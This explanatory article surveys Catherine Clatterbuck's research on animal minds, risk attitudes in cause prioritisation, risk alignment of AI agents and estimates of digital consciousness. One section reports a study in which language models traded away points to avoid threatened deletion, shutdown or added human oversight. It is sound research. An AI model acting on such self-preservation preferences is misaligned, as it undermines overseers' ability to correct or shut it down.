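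In a more recent experiment, reported in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) let bonobos watch someone hide a treat under one of several cups. A human partner could see where it was hidden in some trials but not in others. The partner then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner hadn't seen where the treat was hidden.

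Only three bonobos took part, and Catherine Crockford, who studies apes at the CNRS in Lyon, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three" showed the effect. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, drew the opposite conclusion from much larger samples of apes whose earlier experience couldn't have affected their performance, and suggested that only humans adjust their communication to what others know. Amanda Royka and Laurie Santos raised a different doubt. As Townrow and Krupenye (2025) describe it in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, the data could come from a bonobo that represents its partner's ignorance or from one that can represent only states like knowledge, and so notices only that knowledge is missing.

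The study also does less than Kano's to answer the logical problem. A bonobo could follow the rule "point if the partner had no view of the cups during the hiding". With essentially one cue and one response, an intermediate state adds a link instead of reducing the number of links. By Clatterbuck's reasoning, researchers would need to vary several cues and measure several responses in the same animals to tell the two hypotheses apart.

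### Are humans the only theorisers?

In her dissertation, Clatterbuck examined the idea that only humans form theories. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, give a reason to take this idea seriously. Our lineage has changed far more than the chimpanzees' since the two separated. The human pelvis has a new shape, the brain has tripled in size and we have acquired language, so it would not be surprising if our minds had changed too.

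Other biologists start from the opposite presumption, that related species which behave alike probably think alike. In her prize-winning 2016 article, Clatterbuck traced this disagreement to the nineteenth century. Darwin stressed the continuity between human and animal minds. Conwy Lloyd Morgan is famous for a more cautious principle, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich write in *Building a science of animal minds* that textbooks usually call Morgan the father of comparative psychology.

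Clatterbuck argued that Darwin and Morgan were both applying an older rule, where commentators had often seen a clash between two kinds of parsimony. The rule was Newton's demand that scientists admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain what they observe. A geologist who says that a river carved a valley is citing a true cause, or *vera causa*, because anyone can watch rivers wear away rock. An unrecorded flood would not qualify if the valley were the only evidence for it.

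When we explain animal behaviour, the causes we know best are those at work in our own minds, so our explanations depend heavily on how we think human minds work. David Hume held that people, like animals, learn mostly from experience by habit, and that we should explain similar behaviour in both by the same mental process. This view makes it easy to see human and animal minds as continuous. Someone who thinks human reasoning involves much more than habit can follow the same rule and still hesitate to credit animals with reason, since habit is also a known cause and may be enough to explain what they do.

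In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and her old supervisor, Sober, returned to Morgan and reconstructed an argument that most philosophers had thought fatally flawed (Clatterbuck and Sober 2025). Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if the lower faculty already explains a behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to think the higher one evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober don't mainly aim to defend the canon, but anyone who accepts Morgan's reasoning should be interested in the 2015 paper, because the advantage it describes, better predictions from limited experience, is the kind he required.

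Her work with cognitive scientists is similarly cautious about hierarchical reasoning, another supposed mark of human thought. A structure is hierarchical if its parts combine into larger units, as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. In *Origins of Hierarchical Logical Reasoning*, Dedhe, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2023) warn that hierarchical behaviour doesn't prove that a hierarchical process produced it. Baboons recognise the dominance hierarchy of their troop, for example, but they might do so by simple chaining, inferring that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C.

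The group recommended working out in advance how probable each mental mechanism would make the behaviour, then using Bayes' theorem to infer how probable each mechanism is once the behaviour is observed. Suppose an animal arranges symbols like nested brackets, so that the first one opened is the last one closed. If a hierarchical mechanism would produce this arrangement 80% of the time and a chaining mechanism 40% of the time, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, observing one nested arrangement raises the probability of the hierarchical mechanism from a half to two-thirds. If both would produce it 80% of the time, the probability stays at a half. This is the logical problem in terms of probability, since the observation favours neither mechanism.

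Dedhe and colleagues also wanted researchers to have subjects produce hierarchical sequences rather than just recognise them. Recognition tasks usually offer two options, and a subject can often pick the right one by some simpler method, whereas a subject that builds a sequence step by step has to avoid many wrong options. Monkeys have passed some of these harder tests, but only after extensive training, and the researchers left open whether general hierarchical reasoning is unique to humans.

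## What has she worked on at Rethink Priorities?

Much of Clatterbuck's work at Rethink Priorities is about how to act when nobody knows whether the beings affected can feel anything. She first worked on donors' choices between helping people and helping animals, and has since moved on to AI systems.

### Shrimp, chickens and people

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), Clatterbuck asked how a donor should choose between helping people and helping shrimp. The food industry kills roughly 300 million cows and at least 300 billion shrimp a year. Even if shrimp have only a small chance of being sentient, there are so many of them that expected value tends to favour helping them.

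She gives an example with invented figures. One project would benefit 100 million shrimp by 0.01 units of value each, or a million units in all. If shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, the expected gain is 100,000 units. A project of similar cost would benefit 1,000 people by 40 units each, a gain of 40,000, so the shrimp project has the higher expected value.

Many people find this hard to accept. They could give human suffering more weight than equal suffering in a shrimp, but Clatterbuck doubts that anyone can justify doing so. Nobody has a principled way to choose between twice the weight and a hundred times the weight, and two identical pains would differ in value depending on who felt them. She instead considers risk aversion, which gives bad or disappointing outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

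Suppose a donor can either produce 1,000 units of value for certain or take a 10% chance of producing 20,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000. One simple way to represent risk aversion, which Clatterbuck takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, is to square the probability of the better outcome. The gamble is then worth only 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, and the donor should choose the sure thing. More generally, an option with two possible outcomes is worth

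worst + p² × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better one.

This rule can count for or against the shrimp, depending on what the donor is averse to. Donors who want to avoid the worst states of the world will worry most that shrimp are sentient and suffering in vast numbers. They square the 90% chance that shrimp feel nothing, which reduces it to 81%. They therefore act as if the chance that shrimp are suffering were 19%, which makes helping shrimp almost twice as valuable. Donors who want to avoid achieving nothing will worry most that shrimp aren't sentient and the money does no good. They square the 10% chance of making a difference, which cuts the project's value from 100,000 to 10,000, so they should help people instead.

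Clatterbuck then adds a project that would benefit a million chickens by two units each, with a 90% chance that chickens are sentient. The table shows each project's advantage over doing nothing, calculated from her figures. (Two entries in her own tables don't follow from the rule, but correcting them leaves the ranking unchanged.)

| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference |
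|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| People | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |

Helping the chickens ranks highest in every column because they are numerous and probably sentient. So neither kind of risk aversion gives a general reason to put people first.

Clatterbuck also discusses ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to bet when the probabilities are unknown. Two people might both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one because she has seen it land heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses, the other because she knows nothing about the coin. The second person has a reason to be warier of betting on it. The 10% figure for shrimp is more like her estimate. A donor who dislikes ambiguity might help people instead, or pay for research on whether shrimp are sentient. Clatterbuck doesn't offer a formula for this attitude.

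Hilary Greaves and other philosophers have objected that donors who are averse to making no difference care about their own role in doing good, when they should care about how the world turns out. Clatterbuck replies that such a donor may simply want more of the possible futures to be better than they would otherwise have been, whoever brings this about. This answers the objection, but the donor's aversion can still lead them to reject a change that improves the world's prospects. Suppose a coin toss will give the world 10 units of value on heads and none on tails, and a donor can change the payoffs to none on heads and 11 on tails. The world would then have an even chance of 11 units instead of an even chance of 10. But the change would make things 10 units worse on heads and 11 better on tails, so by the squaring rule it is worth −10 + 0.25 × 21 = −4.75, and the donor should refuse it.

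Another question is how donors should treat several long shots together. If each of five invertebrate species has a 10% chance of being sentient, independently of the others, then a donor who helps all five has about a 41% chance of helping at least one sentient species. If sentience is an ancient trait that all five either share or lack, the chance is still 10%. Some donors who are averse to making no difference could therefore favor invertebrates after all, depending on how sentience evolved.

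Clatterbuck said she aimed to show how much attitudes to risk matter, and she didn't recommend any one of them. She and Fischer pursued the subject in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience*, a 30-page article in the philosophy journal *Ethics* that appeared online in December 2024 and in print in January 2025.

### What changed her mind about causes

WIT also built the Moral Parliament Tool, software for donors who are unsure about more than sentience. A user represents several moral outlooks as members of an imaginary parliament and then chooses how the parliament reaches a decision. The tool thus covers uncertainty about which outlook is right and about what to do given that uncertainty.

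The choice of method can change which projects get funded. For example, 60% of a parliament's members might rate a health project at 10, a chicken project at 6 and a project to prevent human extinction at 0, while the other 40% rate the same projects at 0, 6 and 100. If members vote for every project they rate at 5 or more, the chicken project wins, because everyone votes for it. If each group controls its share of the budget, 60% goes to health and 40% to preventing extinction. If the parliament picks the project with the highest average rating, preventing extinction gets the whole budget, because it averages 40 and the other two average 6.

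In Rethink Priorities' public Q&A in August 2024, Clatterbuck said the size of this effect had struck her. In her view, the choice between methods depends on "what kind of community we want to be" and on whether democratic ideals should govern its decisions. She thought people could make progress on that question even if other moral and factual uncertainties were harder to resolve.

She also said that working with the tools had made her more suspicious of dogmatism and more open to causes that hadn't appealed to her at first, particularly those concerned with the far future. Slight changes in her beliefs about risk or the moral weight of animals could lead her to very different conclusions, so she had come to favour spreading money widely across causes. Animal welfare work impressed her because it held up under many kinds of uncertainty. It combines the high chance of making a difference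 found in global health work with the enormous scale of existential risk work. The chicken project in her 2023 post has the same combination.

### How much risk should an AI agent take?

An AI agent that books travel or manages savings has to take risks for someone else. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which OpenAI funded, Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro (a philosopher at Wisconsin) and Muñoz Morán argue that such an agent can know exactly what its user wants and still choose badly. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate takes the chance but Kate doesn't, and an assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which of them would take it.

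An agent could simply maximise expected value for everyone, but most people don't choose that way. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with two pairs of bets:

- **A:** $1 million for certain.
- **B:** an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

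Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Whatever values someone assigns to the sums of money, these choices can't both maximise expected value, because moving from A to B changes the probabilities in exactly the same way as moving from C to D. The squaring rule can produce both choices. If $1 million is worth one unit to someone and $5 million is worth two, A has an expected value of 1 and B of 1.09, so this person should choose B to maximise expected value. With squared probabilities, B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than A, while D is still worth more than C (0.02 against 0.0121).

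Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways of designing an AI agent. A "proxy" learns and copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developer sets or limits. They think the choice should depend on the context, including the stakes and the effects on other people. A proxy for a reckless user will also be reckless, and its mistakes may harm people who never agreed to the risk.

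For this reason they also consider developers, who could face legal claims, reputational damage and moral blame over a reckless agent. If nobody settles in advance how users and developers share responsibility, an agent may do harm that no one can be held accountable for.

A developer who wants to build a proxy still has to find out the user's attitude to risk. People's choices between imaginary gambles are a poor guide to what they actually do, and different ways of asking give inconsistent answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore judge some methods much more reliable than others. The choice of method matters because an agent trained on poor answers would reproduce an attitude its user doesn't have.

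### Do language models have stable preferences?

AI systems may also have preferences about what happens to them. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a game in which a model could choose 1, 2 or 3 and would score that many points. In five versions, they told the model that choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight. In a sixth version, they instead offered free time for choosing 2.

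The severity of the penalty, or the amount of free time, ran from 0 to 10, and each model played 50 times at each level. If the penalty mattered to a model, it should take the three points when the penalty was mild and give them up when it was severe. Level 0 had no penalty, which tested whether a model was merely reacting to an alarming word.

In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the model's choices changed with severity by more than chance would explain. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five of the 48 (10.4%) as showing coherent preferences, one with a smooth change and four with a sharp switch. Another 17 showed what they called weak trade-offs, and 26 (54.2%) showed none.

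Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as the threatened restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points only when threatened with deletion, but did so at any chance of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking points until the chance of deletion reached about 50%.

The 10.4% figure probably understates how systematic the models were. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they moved in the same direction at every step from 0 to 10. A single small reversal, which could easily occur by chance in 50 games, put the combination in a lower class. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as the restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but this counts as a weak trade-off. The strict criterion doesn't explain the 26 combinations with no trade-off as easily.

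Even a coherent pattern might not reflect a preference about the model's own fate. A deleted player can't score any more points, so a model might avoid deletion just to keep playing. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round, with ten games at each level. The results didn't fit a pure points strategy or any other clear pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a unified set of preferences.

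### The Digital Consciousness Model

At the end of her 2023 post, Clatterbuck predicted that digital minds would raise the shrimp problem in a more extreme form, because they could be even more numerous and it would be even harder to judge whether they were sentient. In January 2026, Rethink Priorities released its first attempt at such a judgement, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026). Clatterbuck is the corresponding author. In the paper, "conscious" means having subjective experience of any kind.

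Researchers disagree deeply about what consciousness is, so the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM) includes 13 "stances" instead of a single theory. Some are scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a conscious system makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Others are more informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

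Each stance treats some of 20 general features, such as attention or intelligence, as evidence of consciousness. Many features are hard to observe, so the DCM infers them from 206 more specific indicators. These range from whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules to how well it solves visual puzzles. A calculation goes as follows:

1. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator.
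2. A computer turns these estimates into a random list of indicators that are present or absent. An indicator with a probability of 0.8 will be present on about 80% of such lists.
3. For each stance, the computer uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each feature, and then the probability that the system is conscious.
4. It repeats this for hundreds of lists, then averages the results across stances, giving more weight to those that experts find more plausible.

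A feature's effect depends on how much more common it is in conscious systems than in others, and on how rare it is in systems that aren't conscious. If a stance rates a feature as strong evidence on both counts, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and finding it absent multiplies them by about 0.3. Shiller and colleagues gave every system a starting probability of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. Finding this one feature would raise the probability to about 57%, and finding it absent would lower it to about 6%.

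Sixteen experts supplied estimates for language models available in 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though only six of them covered every indicator. Two did so for chickens. The team supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed scripts to imitate a psychotherapist. Thirteen experts rated the stances.

| System | Overall probability | Range across stances | Effect of the evidence on the odds |
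|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 | × 28 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 | × 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | × 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.03 at most | × 0.05 |

The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than in ELIZA. Four of the 13 stances raised the models' probability of being conscious above one in six. The models did best on the stance that emphasises complex thinking and worst on those that emphasise biology. Chickens did very well on biology and on having a body to control.

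Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the 2024 models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose one in six as the starting point partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim it is correct. If the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.43, someone who starts at 50% should end at about 30%, and someone who starts at 1% should end at about 0.4%. Shiller and colleagues have more confidence in the comparisons between systems. The order of the four systems stayed the same for every starting point they tried. Whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability of consciousness also stayed the same, with one exception among the individual stances.

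They also admit that 0.85 looks low for humans. One reason is that the calculation treats humans as an unfamiliar species, using only the 206 indicators and leaving out what people know from their own experience. With a starting probability of 50%, the result rises to 0.95. Some theories may also be wrong, or the list may lack important indicators. The figure for chickens is low partly because some theories require an animal to represent its own mental states, and their defenders doubt that chickens can.

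Other weaknesses could affect the comparisons. The calculation treats indicators as separate pieces of evidence even when they have a common cause, so it can count the same evidence more than once. Some indicators also require a judgement close to the one at issue. For example, one indicator is whether a system has consistent preferences, and *Beyond Mimicry* showed that the answer can depend on how strictly researchers define consistency. Anyone who thinks all the current theories are poor has little reason to move far from their initial estimate, whatever the indicators show.

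The January results are also about older systems. In August 2026, *The Economist* used the DCM in an article on consciousness in language models. According to a note Shiller and colleagues added to their paper, the article used the same indicators but with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version.

A month later, Muñoz Morán and a group that included several Google DeepMind researchers published a different Bayesian model in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts theories by the level of a system's organisation on which consciousness would depend if the theory were true. The five levels are, in order, outward behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the system, the organisation of a living body, and that body's relationship with its surroundings.

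Chandaria and colleagues' results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They found that the disagreement between a sceptic and an optimist depended as much on which level each thought was the important one as on how each read the evidence. They warn that the range shows only how sensitive such calculations are to their assumptions, and doesn't set limits on the true probability.
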